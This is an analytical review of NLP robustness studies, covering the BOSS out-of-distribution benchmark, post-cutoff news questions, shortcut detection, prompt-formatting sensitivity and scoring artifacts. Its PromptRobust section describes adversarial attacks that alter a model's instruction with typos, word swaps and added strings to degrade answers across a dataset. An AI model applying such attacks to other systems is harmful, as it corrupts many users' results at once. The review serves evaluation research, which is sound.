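Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested several shifts, including the move from short film reviews in SST-2 to long ones on IMDb. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that pairs like this are too similar to test robustness. They compared datasets using SimCSE, a model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, and SST and IMDb scored 84.62 out of 100 for similarity. Other common pairs were less alike but so easy that models lost little accuracy on them. Yuan and colleagues also criticized GLUE-X for choosing its test sets mainly by popularity, and used fixed rules to choose the datasets for their own benchmark, BOSS.

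### The design of BOSS

BOSS covers five tasks, with one ID dataset for training and three OOD datasets for testing in each. Yuan and colleagues chose the 20 datasets by three rules:

1. The training dataset must be large and varied enough to teach the task.
2. The datasets for a task must differ from one another, as measured by SimCSE.
3. The shift must be hard. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the training dataset, tried them on the candidates, and favoured those on which the score fell a long way.

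| Task | Training data (ID) | Test data (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon product reviews | SST (film reviews), SemEval (tweets), DynaSent (sentences meant to be hard for sentiment models) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | AdvCivil (comments altered by attack programs), Implicit Hate (veiled hate speech), ToxiGen (machine-written statements) |
| NLI | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (machine-written pairs that people revised) |
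| Named entity recognition: finding names of people, places and so on | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (news), E-NER (legal documents), WNUT (social media) |
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdversarialQA (questions written to fool models), NewsQA (news), SearchQA (trivia questions with search results) |

The drops are much larger than in 2020. A T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.94% on new Amazon reviews, but 75.16% on SST, 49.90% on SemEval and 47.38% on DynaSent.

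The third rule leaves room for improvement, which a benchmark needs, but it also makes the drops partly a result of selection. If researchers try ten sources of text and keep the three on which a model did worst, the average drop on those three will overstate the drop expected on a source picked at random. BOSS can therefore show which of two models performs better under hard shifts, but not how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use.

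Some of the drop may also come from tests that are harder for any model. GPT-3.5 Turbo provides a rough estimate of this effect because Yuan and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning it on Amazon reviews. With no worked examples, it scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent, a drop of 11 points, while T5 dropped 44 points. On SST, GPT-3.5 dropped 9 points and T5 dropped 16. If GPT-3.5's drops mainly reflect difficulty, then difficulty explains about a quarter of T5's drop on DynaSent and over half of its drop on SST.

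DynaSent has the same problem as AdvGLUE. Kumar and Mishra describe it as made with adversarial methods to mislead models trained on standard sentiment data, and T5 was such a model. AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA also contain text that people or programs produced to fool a model. At least 4 of the 15 OOD datasets therefore do not represent purely natural shift.

### When better ID scores bring better OOD scores

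If a model's score on familiar (ID) text predicted its score on unfamiliar (OOD) text, developers would not need to collect test data from every possible source. To test whether it does, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of their models, varying the model size, the number of training steps and examples, and the number of parameters that training could change. They plotted each version's ID score against its OOD score and found three main patterns, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

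| ID score | OOD score, linear | OOD score, piecewise linear | OOD score, V-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 35 | 42 |
| 70 | 46 | 37 | 38 |
| 80 | 52 | 39 | 34 |
| 90 | 58 | 55 | 46 |

In the linear pattern, every gain on familiar text brings a proportional gain on unfamiliar text, so the OOD score is easy to forecast. In the piecewise linear pattern, the OOD score hardly moves until the ID score passes a turning point, then rises quickly. Extending the trend from the first three rows of that column would give 41 in the last row instead of 55. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts, which help only on the training dataset, and learn the task itself later. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that accuracy on HANS kept rising long after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

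The V-shaped pattern, in which the OOD score first fell and then rose, occurred mainly in NLI. Yuan and colleagues explain it by analogy with research on larger models, where medium-sized models sometimes do worse than small ones because they have learned an easier "distractor task". In NLI, the distractor task would be spotting word overlap between premise and hypothesis. A weak model does neither task well, a better one learns to spot overlap, and a still better one learns inference.

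Part of the V could also arise because barely trained models always give the most common answer. T0-3B and T5-3B, two models with 3 billion parameters, both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI when prompted without examples, probably because each gave the same answer every time. The smaller T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI scored only 37.06%. A barely trained model that always gives the most common answer would therefore beat a partly trained one that has begun to use all three labels. A model's OOD score could fall during training even if the model never learned to rely on word overlap.

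Models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on the altered comments in AdvCivil, a result that fits none of the three patterns. Yuan and colleagues again attribute this to shortcuts, because an attack that removes a shortcut does the most damage to the models that rely on it most.

The results for prompted models suggest that the mix of labels also matters. T0-3B got 10.6% right on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with worked examples got 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100%, as they would if T0-3B almost always answered "toxic" and LLaMA-7B almost always "not toxic". If so, about a tenth of Civil Comments is toxic, compared with about four fifths of AdvCivil. Anything that makes a model answer "not toxic" more often would then tend to raise its Civil Comments score and lower its AdvCivil score, whatever the model has learned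 about toxic language. This label shift would be in addition to the attack, and could by itself produce a negative relation between the two scores.

### Five robustness methods on harder tests

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to retest five methods that earlier papers had credited with improving robustness. The table gives percent accuracy for T5 models fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

| Method | What it does | Amazon (ID) | SST | SemEval | DynaSent |
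|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 90.94 | 75.16 | 49.90 | 47.38 |
| EDA | adds copies of the training texts with random small edits | 91.66 | 75.82 | 48.02 | 46.39 |
| FreeLB | perturbs the embeddings during training | 91.39 | 76.66 | 47.88 | 47.94 |
| Focal loss | gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | 91.02 | 76.76 | 50.11 | 46.20 |
| Label smoothing | trains the model to be slightly less than certain | 90.19 | 76.19 | 46.35 | 47.31 |
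| Ensemble | trains the model alongside a second one that relies on shortcuts | 50.72 | 63.36 | 54.98 | 41.83 |

None of the methods comes close to closing a 40-point gap. FreeLB did best overall, improving scores on 8 of the 12 OOD datasets outside toxicity detection and raising the average across the 12 by about 0.8 points. The ensemble did worst, gaining only on SemEval while losing 40 points on Amazon reviews.

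EDA's results show why a single improved OOD score can mislead. EDA lowered accuracy on MNLI from 89.40% to 65.57%, perhaps because deleting or replacing a word can change the correct label while the training data keep the old one. Yet on ContractNLI, it appeared to raise accuracy from 37.06% to 46.25%. T0-3B and T5-3B scored almost exactly the same, at 46.29%, so the model was probably giving one answer most of the time.

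### Fine-tuning or prompting

By 2023 a developer could choose between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a large one. The next table compares the two options. Each cell gives the score on the ID dataset, followed by the average over the three OOD datasets. The small model is DeBERTa for named entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. The prompts for the large models included a few worked examples from the ID dataset. Scores are percent accuracy in the first two rows and F1 in the others.

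| Task | Small model, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, prompted | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 / 57.5 | 90.6 / 58.7 | 84.3 / 52.3 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| NLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 90.6 / 51.9 | 39.8 / 30.3 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 / 54.2 | 46.8 / 46.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 / 50.8 | 94.4 / 52.9 | 67.6 / 41.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

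Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better on ID data and that large models with in-context learning should be preferred on OOD data. The table clearly supports the first conclusion. The second holds for text-davinci-003, OpenAI's largest model in the comparison, but only by a modest margin. It beat the small fine-tuned model on 7 of these 12 OOD datasets, with its biggest leads on SearchQA, DynaSent and SemEval, and lost on the other 5.

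LLaMA-7B is also much larger than the small models, but it did worse than they did on every OOD average, so in-context learning alone was not enough to give a model the advantage. Text-davinci-003 differed from LLaMA-7B in size and in being trained to follow instructions, and either difference could explain its success. LLaMA-7B scored under 1 on named entity recognition, probably because it didn't produce answers in a usable form.

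Unlike BOSS, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) compares the two methods using the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. Both methods generalized about equally well to challenging datasets, and the results of both varied a lot between runs. So the prompted models' lead in BOSS probably comes from the models rather than from prompting itself.

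The two studies answer different practical questions, though. Mosbach and colleagues show that fine-tuning need not make a model more fragile, which is useful to someone with one model and 16 labelled examples. Yuan and colleagues studied a choice closer to the one facing someone who has 100,000 labelled examples and can also pay for a large commercial model.

Fine-tuning on more data didn't seem to make models worse on unfamiliar text. T5-3B fine-tuned on five examples scored 42.7% on DynaSent and 34.9% on ANLI. Fine-tuned on the full training datasets, it scored 51.1% on DynaSent and 46.0% on ANLI.

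Yuan and colleagues also tried taking the worked examples from the OOD dataset's own training data. LLaMA-7B and text-davinci-003 usually did worse with these than with ID examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did about the same, even though the new examples were more like the test. The exception was question answering, where all three models improved. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the question-answering datasets differ more in the length and style of their questions, so matching examples give the model more precise instructions.

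### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

Calling Amazon reviews "in-distribution" and tweets "out-of-distribution" (OOD) makes sense for a T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, but little sense for text-davinci-003, which had seen only a few of those reviews in its prompt and an unknown amount of both kinds of text in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that some of the large models' OOD scores may be too high because the models had already seen the test data, which is called *contamination*.

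Contamination is different from ordinary familiarity. If a model was trained on a test question and its answer, it may be repeating the answer from memory, so we can learn little from its score. A model trained on millions of tweets outside the test set has learned something useful about tweets, but testing it on tweets no longer shows how it handles an unfamiliar kind of text.

SearchQA may show a third possibility, that a model answers from facts it learned in training. SearchQA's questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and each comes with search results that should contain the answer. LLaMA-7B scored 45.8 on this dataset without any worked examples, ahead of the fine-tuned T5's 37.5, although T5 beat it by 34 points on SQuAD and 23 on NewsQA. A large model trained on a lot of trivia may not need the search results. This helps a user who wants the answer, but it isn't evidence that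 the model is better at finding answers in unfamiliar text.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a shift in time is the only one anyone can confirm for such models, so tests should use data released after a model's training data ends. This rules out copying from the training data but does not guarantee much of a shift. A film review written next month will mostly resemble last year's reviews, so a model could do well on it without being robust to unfamiliar text.

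### Questions from after the cutoff

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used questions about the news, where time matters more. They took two sets of questions from the RealTime QA dataset, one from 2023, before the cutoff of every model in the study, and one from August to December 2025, after all the cutoffs. They included the question's date in each prompt and asked for an exact answer, without multiple-choice options.

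The 15 models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Five were ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The other ten were reasoning models that developers had made from such models through reinforcement learning (which rewards good solutions), fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, or distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the averages from the paper's main text.

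| Kind of model | Correct, 2023 | Correct, 2025 | Refused, 2023 | Refused, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.31% | 5.22% | – | 24.52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.39% | 3.77% | – | 16.66% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | near zero | near zero | 73.55% | 77.39% |
| Distilled | – | – | – | 8.15% |

Kini and colleagues count a high refusal rate on the 2025 questions as good, because a model should say when it doesn't know. By that standard, the distilled models and those trained by reinforcement learning got worse. The models fine-tuned on reasoning refused more often, but they had not learned to recognize what they didn't know, since they refused nearly as many questions from 2023 as from 2025.

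The accuracy figures are less informative. The ordinary models' accuracy fell by about one point between 2023 and 2025, but it could not have fallen far because they had answered only 6% of the 2023 questions correctly. Scores were low because small models retain few news stories and the test accepted only exact matches. Some of the 2025 answers can also be guessed. One question asks which illness could be more severe in the US this year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, and a model could answer "flu" without having been trained on any news from 2025.

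Differences in model size also weaken the comparison between groups. Kini and colleagues compare each group with the same average for the ordinary models, which have up to 14 billion parameters. The models trained by reinforcement learning have only 1.5 and 4 billion, so size may explain part of their lower accuracy on the 2025 questions.

These models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and they could not search the web during the test. The results therefore raise concerns about how some small open models are trained, but they are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

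### Missing knowledge and failed generalization

Kini and colleagues label this test "OOD robustness", but it measures something different from BOSS. Suppose a model's training data end in June 2025 and a user asks who won an election held that October. The model can't work out the answer, however well it generalizes, because the information is in neither its training data nor the prompt. The best it can do is answer that it lacks the information. If the user pastes in a news report of the result and the model still names the loser, it has failed to generalize, because the prompt contained the answer.

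The two failures also have different remedies. More recent training data or a search tool can supply a missing fact, but neither will necessarily help a model that misreads a report because the style is unfamiliar.

A test could separate the two explanations by supplying the relevant article with every question, for both 2023 and 2025. If accuracy were lower for 2025 only when the articles were left out, the model would be missing knowledge. If accuracy were lower for 2025 even with the articles, something about the newer text, such as new names or slang, would be making it harder for the model. Researchers would still have to check whether people also found the newer articles harder.

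BOSS largely meets this condition, because the prompt contains the review or passage to be judged. But it has the opposite weakness, because a large model may already know the answer. News published after the cutoff avoids that problem, so giving a model new articles with questions about their content would test generalization better than either.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

If resistance to attacks and performance under natural shift improved together, developers could work on both at once. In BOSS, adversarial training with FreeLB slightly improved performance on most of the OOD datasets, which is mildly encouraging. The results on AdvCivil suggest the opposite, although the mix of labels may be responsible.

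*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale et al., 2022) compared several ways of changing the training data and measured both OOD and adversarial robustness. Adding data, either from other datasets or by augmentation, improved both. Filtering the training data had helped with OOD text in NLI, but it lowered OOD accuracy in question answering and image classification. Whether the two kinds of robustness rise together therefore seems to depend on the method and the task.

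In their 2024 study of two Llama 2 models and Mixtral, Yang and colleagues tried both rewriting unfamiliar inputs and a method designed to resist attacks. The second method has the model look for suspicious words, rewrite the text without them, check the result and then answer.

This second method lowered the larger Llama 2's accuracy on sentiment questions with attacked prompts from 77.4% to 58.3%, but raised it on Flipkart reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. It improved Mixtral's accuracy on both, from 80.2% to 85.5% on the attacked prompts and from 80.7% to 84.7% on the reviews. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the fall on attacked prompts strongly influenced the negative relation they reported for the larger Llama 2.

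Their calculation makes the results even less certain. For each model and dataset, they rescaled the three or four scores, one per method, so that the worst became 0 and the best became 1. They then fitted a line through the rescaled scores and used its slope to measure correlation. Rescaling makes small differences look as important as large ones. Mixtral's scores spanned only 4.3 points on Flipkart, or about 13 of the 300 reviews, and 16.3 points on attacked prompts, but both ranges run from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

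One of the scores also looks like a misprint. The paper reports that rewriting raised the smaller Llama 2's accuracy on the DDXPlus patient records from 14.0% to 60.0%. The recall printed for the same result is 16.0%, and accuracy and recall are equal in nearly all the other results on this dataset and Flipkart. If the true accuracy was 16.0%, the largest gain in the study shrinks from 46 percentage points to 2. With so few data points, one error like this could change the slope. The study shows that a method can help with one kind of robustness and hurt the other, but not that the relation depends on a model's size.

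A related question in image research is whether models still resist attacks when the images come from a new source. Kumar and Mishra cite OODRobustBench, which found that resistance declines considerably. Models that resisted attacks better on familiar images also resisted them better on unfamiliar ones, in a close linear relation. This is encouraging for anyone comparing defences, but it does not mean that models with more resistance to attacks are more accurate on new, unaltered images.

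### Whether OOD tests reveal shortcuts

Many researchers use out-of-distribution (OOD) tests to find out whether a model has learned a task or only its shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether these tests can do so for question answering. They ranked popular models trained on SQuAD, along with some of their own, in two ways.

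The first ranking used accuracy on five OOD datasets. The second used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing the phrase in the passage that is closest to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's test questions by whether the shortcut would give the correct answer, then calculated how much lower a model's accuracy was on the questions where it would not.

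They compared the rankings with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They also trained a RoBERTa-large model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Accuracy lost without shortcuts, after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
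| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher agreement for the first two datasets.)

Three of the OOD datasets were slightly better than SQuAD's own test questions for ranking the models, and two were much worse. Even the NewsQA ranking, which had fairly high overall agreement, did not put the best model first. Someone who picked the top model on NewsQA or Natural Questions could end up with one that relied 23% more on shortcuts. Gupta and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2023 after testing the pairs of training and test data most common at the main NLP conferences.

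Part of the reason is that different datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA depended on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD itself. Such a shortcut could therefore help a model do well on an OOD test. But this can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA has the shortcuts too and still gave the best ranking.

BOSS favours datasets on which models' scores fall furthest. T5's score fell from 93.1 on SQuAD to 63.8 on NewsQA, 51.2 on AdversarialQA and 37.5 on SearchQA. By that rule SearchQA is the best of the three tests, but in these results it was by far the worst at exposing shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that its format is the reason, because it puts markers between the pieces of text a model has to read. If they are right, T5 may have done badly on SearchQA partly because it had never seen such markers.

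## Altered prompts

The word-level attacks in AdvGLUE change the text that a model has to judge, such as a film review. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues left the texts unchanged and altered the instruction that a prompted model receives with them. People often reuse one instruction for many texts, so a harmful change to it can spoil many answers instead of one. If a company runs a single prompt on 10,000 customer reviews, such a change can spoil all 10,000 answers.

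Their attacker looks for the change δ to the prompt P that does the most damage across a whole dataset D:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}\big[f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big].$$

Here f is the model, x is a text with correct answer y, ℒ is the loss, and 𝒞 is the set of allowed changes. Because the losses are summed, a change that makes ten answers wrong but corrects twenty others probably doesn't help the attacker.

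Zhu and colleagues compare prompt attacks with the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, which also have to work across a dataset. Unlike a trigger, a prompt attack edits the instruction, is meant to keep its meaning, and does not need gradients. It still takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to run each candidate prompt on many texts. A search took about 100 passes through the data on average, so the researchers used at most 1,000 texts per dataset, and only 200 from each GLUE dataset for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

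The study was first titled *PromptBench*, a name now used for a software library for evaluating language models. In *PromptBench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe the library, which includes the original attacks, as a heavily extended version of the project.

Zhu and colleagues say they want to simulate ordinary mistakes, such as typos and odd word choices, rather than attacks. But their search keeps the mistakes that lower performance the most. Their results are therefore close to the worst case for plausible mistakes, and a random typo should usually lower performance much less.

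### Seven ways to alter an instruction

The study adapts six older attacks and adds one of its own. The table shows how each attack changed a prompt that asks the model, "as a mathematics instructor", to calculate the answer to a problem. The last column gives the average performance drop rate (PDR), the fraction of the model's performance with unaltered prompts that is lost under attack.

| Attack | What it changes | Example | Average PDR |
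|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | characters | "instructorr", "answers" | 0.21 |
| DeepWordBug | characters | "iestructor", "answex" | 0.17 |
| TextFooler | words | "instructor" becomes "prof", "answer" becomes "address" | 0.31 |
| BERT-Attack | words | "answer" becomes "sum" | 0.33 |
| CheckList | adds random characters | "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 0.12 |
| StressTest | adds an irrelevant phrase | "and false is not true" | 0.11 |
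| Semantic | the whole prompt | "Compute the result of" | 0.22 |

For the semantic attack, GPT-4 wrote versions of the prompt in six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French, and Google Translate converted them back into English.

Eight of the 13 datasets come from GLUE. The others are one for reading comprehension, one for math, two for translation, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as "sentiment analysis tool". They tried both types with and without three worked examples, which made four kinds of prompt, and kept the three best of each kind. Seven attacks on these 12 prompts give 84 altered prompts for each pair of model and dataset. There were 57 pairs, because the researchers attacked five models but skipped four datasets for Vicuna and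 Llama 2, which gave meaningless output on them. The total is 84 × 57 = 4,788 altered prompts.

Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and judged at least 85% of them acceptable. They did not check CheckList or StressTest, which only add text. Their standard seems to have been lenient, since they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", though they rejected a prompt that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'". Some of the examples in the table also change the task by asking for a sum, which is the answer to only some math problems, or an address, which is never the answer.

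Excluding the prompts people had rejected lowered the average PDR only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31 for BERT-Attack and from 0.31 to 0.29 for TextFooler. This suggests that the rejected prompts don't explain the result. However, the averages for CheckList and StressTest also changed, even though nobody had judged those prompts, so the two calculations must also differ in some other way.

### Which models and prompts lost the most

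Replacing words reduced performance the most. The paper's introduction reports an average loss of 39% from word-level attacks, but its table lists 31% and 33%, and the discussion of that table uses 33%. The losses also varied widely. BERT-Attack's average loss of 33% had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some prompts lost nearly all their performance and others lost almost none.

The next table gives each model's average PDR and its accuracy on two GLUE tasks before any attack. Random guessing would score about 50% on both.

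| Model | Average PDR | SST-2, clean prompts | QNLI, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama 2 13B (chat) | 0.51 | 90.3% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 92.9% | 77.5% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 94.8% | 85.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | – | – |

Vicuna looks by far the most fragile, but it scored well below chance on SST-2 with clean prompts, most likely because it often failed to give a usable label. The researchers also made the drop look larger by choosing the best three of ten prompts. Vicuna's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points, so those three might average around 37%. Switching from one of them to an ordinary prompt would give a PDR of over 0.4, without any attack.

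GPT-4's low figure has a different problem. Searching for prompts that harm GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with prompts they had built against ChatGPT. Prompts built against one model usually did less harm to another. On Flan-UL2, ChatGPT's BERT-Attack prompts caused a drop of only 0.08, compared with 0.16 for those built against Flan-UL2 itself. GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 have the same average, but only Flan-UL2's was measured with prompts built against the model being tested.

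GPT-4 appeared robust except on ChatGPT's BERT-Attack prompts, where it lost 0.27, not far below ChatGPT's own loss of 0.34. It lost only 0.02 to 0.03 on the prompts with typos. The difference is probably because some of the word replacements changed the task and GPT-4 followed the new instructions.

Adding worked examples to the prompt helped: zero-shot prompts had an average PDR of about 0.33, compared with 0.21 for few-shot prompts. Examples probably help because they show the model both the task and the form of the answer, so less depends on the exact wording of the instruction. Whether the prompt described a task or a role made almost no difference.

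### Does the model's attention shift?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the errors occur because altered prompts draw the model's attention towards the changed words and away from the words it needs. In one example, a random string reduces the model's focus on "good" in the text, and in another, the typo "Qetermine" draws its focus away from "awful".

Each word's attention score was either the size of the loss's gradient at that word or the change in the loss when the word was deleted. Despite the name, these scores don't measure the attention weights inside the model. They show how sensitive the result is to each word, which isn't the same as showing how the model reached it.

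The evidence is also partly circular, because attacks such as TextFooler already target the words whose deletion has the largest effect. High scores at the same positions after the change would therefore be unsurprising.

My main doubt about the explanation would remain even with better measurements: it fits opposite results equally well.

Adding "and true is true" to a prompt sometimes improved the answers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the model focusing more on the label and the key words. If a shift in focus can explain both errors and improvements, it does not predict which one a given change will cause. A better test would check, across many altered prompts, whether the shift is larger for harmful changes than for harmless ones.

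The search for words that make prompts vulnerable was also inconclusive. On CoLA, prompts containing "acting" or "detection" were more robust than those with "analyze" or "assess", but on MRPC the same words appeared in both robust and vulnerable prompts.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

A prompt's format can also change while its words stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied formatting choices that seem unimportant. They described each format with a small grammar. A field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules cover capitalization, the spacing between fields, and whether a list uses letters, numbers or Roman numerals. A program can then generate hundreds of formats that a careful user might choose, while keeping the worked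 examples and their order the same.

Sclar and colleagues define the *spread* as the accuracy of the best prompt format minus that of the worst. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The abstract gives a maximum of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but a later experiment with 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

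In one case, a model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the 4.3% score suggests that the colons pushed the model towards one or two wrong labels rather than stopping it from understanding the passages.

Testing every format on every question would be slow, so their method, FormatSpread, spends most of its effort on the formats likely to be best or worst:

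1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. After S correct answers out of N, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α + S and β + N − S, where α and β express the initial guess.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the distribution.
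4. Halfway through the budget, it starts looking for the lowest accuracy instead.

A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and is tested again, which rarely happens to a format that has already proved mediocre. With 51,200 test answers for 320 formats, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally came within 4 points.

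Some of the median spread of 7.5 points may be luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 70% with every format, but the format changed at random which questions the model got right. Over 1,000 questions, the best of ten formats would beat the worst by about 4.5 points. Luck can't explain spreads of 50 points or more.

Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14.1% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found similar effects on multiple-choice tests. Changes such as replacing the option letters with rare symbols moved Yi-6B from third place among 11 models to seventh or eighth.

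### Wrong answers or wrong format?

All of these studies rely on a program to decide whether an answer is correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from that program rather than from the model.

Two scoring methods are common. One searches the response for an expected string. If the right answer is option B, "Paris", and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "Paris" rather than "B", the program may mark the answer wrong. The other compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, regardless of what it would write. If the model was about to begin with "The answer is", all the option letters may have tiny probabilities, and their order may mean little.

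Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4o. They scored the answers in the usual way and then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with 12 templates and so small a deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

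The table shows how closely model rankings agreed across templates, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual scoring | Ranking agreement, model judge | Questions with the same result on all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
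| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH result is especially persuasive because it doesn't rely on a model as judge. The usual scoring program for MATH, which recognizes equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5, produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

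Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when a program matched the start of the response, but only 11% did when it compared probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues combined altered prompts with AdvGLUE's altered texts, GPT-4 scored exactly 0% on both SST-2 and QQP with the BERT-Attack prompts. Both tasks have only two classes, so a score of zero suggests that the model's labels were unusable or that the prompt no longer specified the right ones.

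Hua and colleagues say that correctness varied little between templates, but the last column of the table shows that nearly half the GPQA questions had a different result on at least one template. Average accuracy was stable because the gains and losses cancelled out. The study used sensible rewordings rather than typos or prompts chosen to do harm, so it does not directly test the attacks in *PromptRobust*.

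No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but some later studies avoid the matching problem by asking models for a number. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had models rate texts on scales that differed in format, range or sign. For Qwen3.8 27B, changing the range moved 19.1% of texts into a different category at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.0% at the highest. Across three open models, more reasoning reduced the sensitivity only slightly.

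*Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared 27 marking prompts. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 grade points depending on the prompt, GPT's only from 8.8 to 9.5, and each model had a different best prompt. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, such as in how specific the marking criteria were.

Model judges can also be sensitive to their own prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under two equivalent prompts on only 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a response against a known answer. Hua and colleagues got almost the same accuracies with a second judge, and human markings agreed closely with the judge's.

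Whether a badly formatted answer counts as a failure also depends on how the model is used. A person reading the response can see that "Paris" is correct, but software that accepts only "A", "B", "C" or "D" will reject it, so the sensitivity is a fault in that setting.

### Accuracy and rankings in 2026

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a software tool for altering prompts. It cites accuracy losses of up to 12% and single changes that reverse the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. Both figures come from *Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, but both need correction.

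The 12% comes from the abstract, and the paper's more detailed tables contain larger losses. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1-8B's average on six multiple-choice benchmarks from 43.48% to 21.87%. With worked examples in the prompt, the average fell from 33.13% to 10.67%, far below random guessing. In these tests, the scoring program accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag, so the model had probably stopped using the tag. Hua and colleagues' objection could therefore apply to the largest losses.

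The strongest models in the study had steadier scores. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points from rewording the questions and 1.9 from the quotation marks. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 4.6 to 5.7 points from rewording but less than 1 from the quotation marks.

*Brittlebench* also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question, and P the version of the prompt. The total variance splits into two parts:

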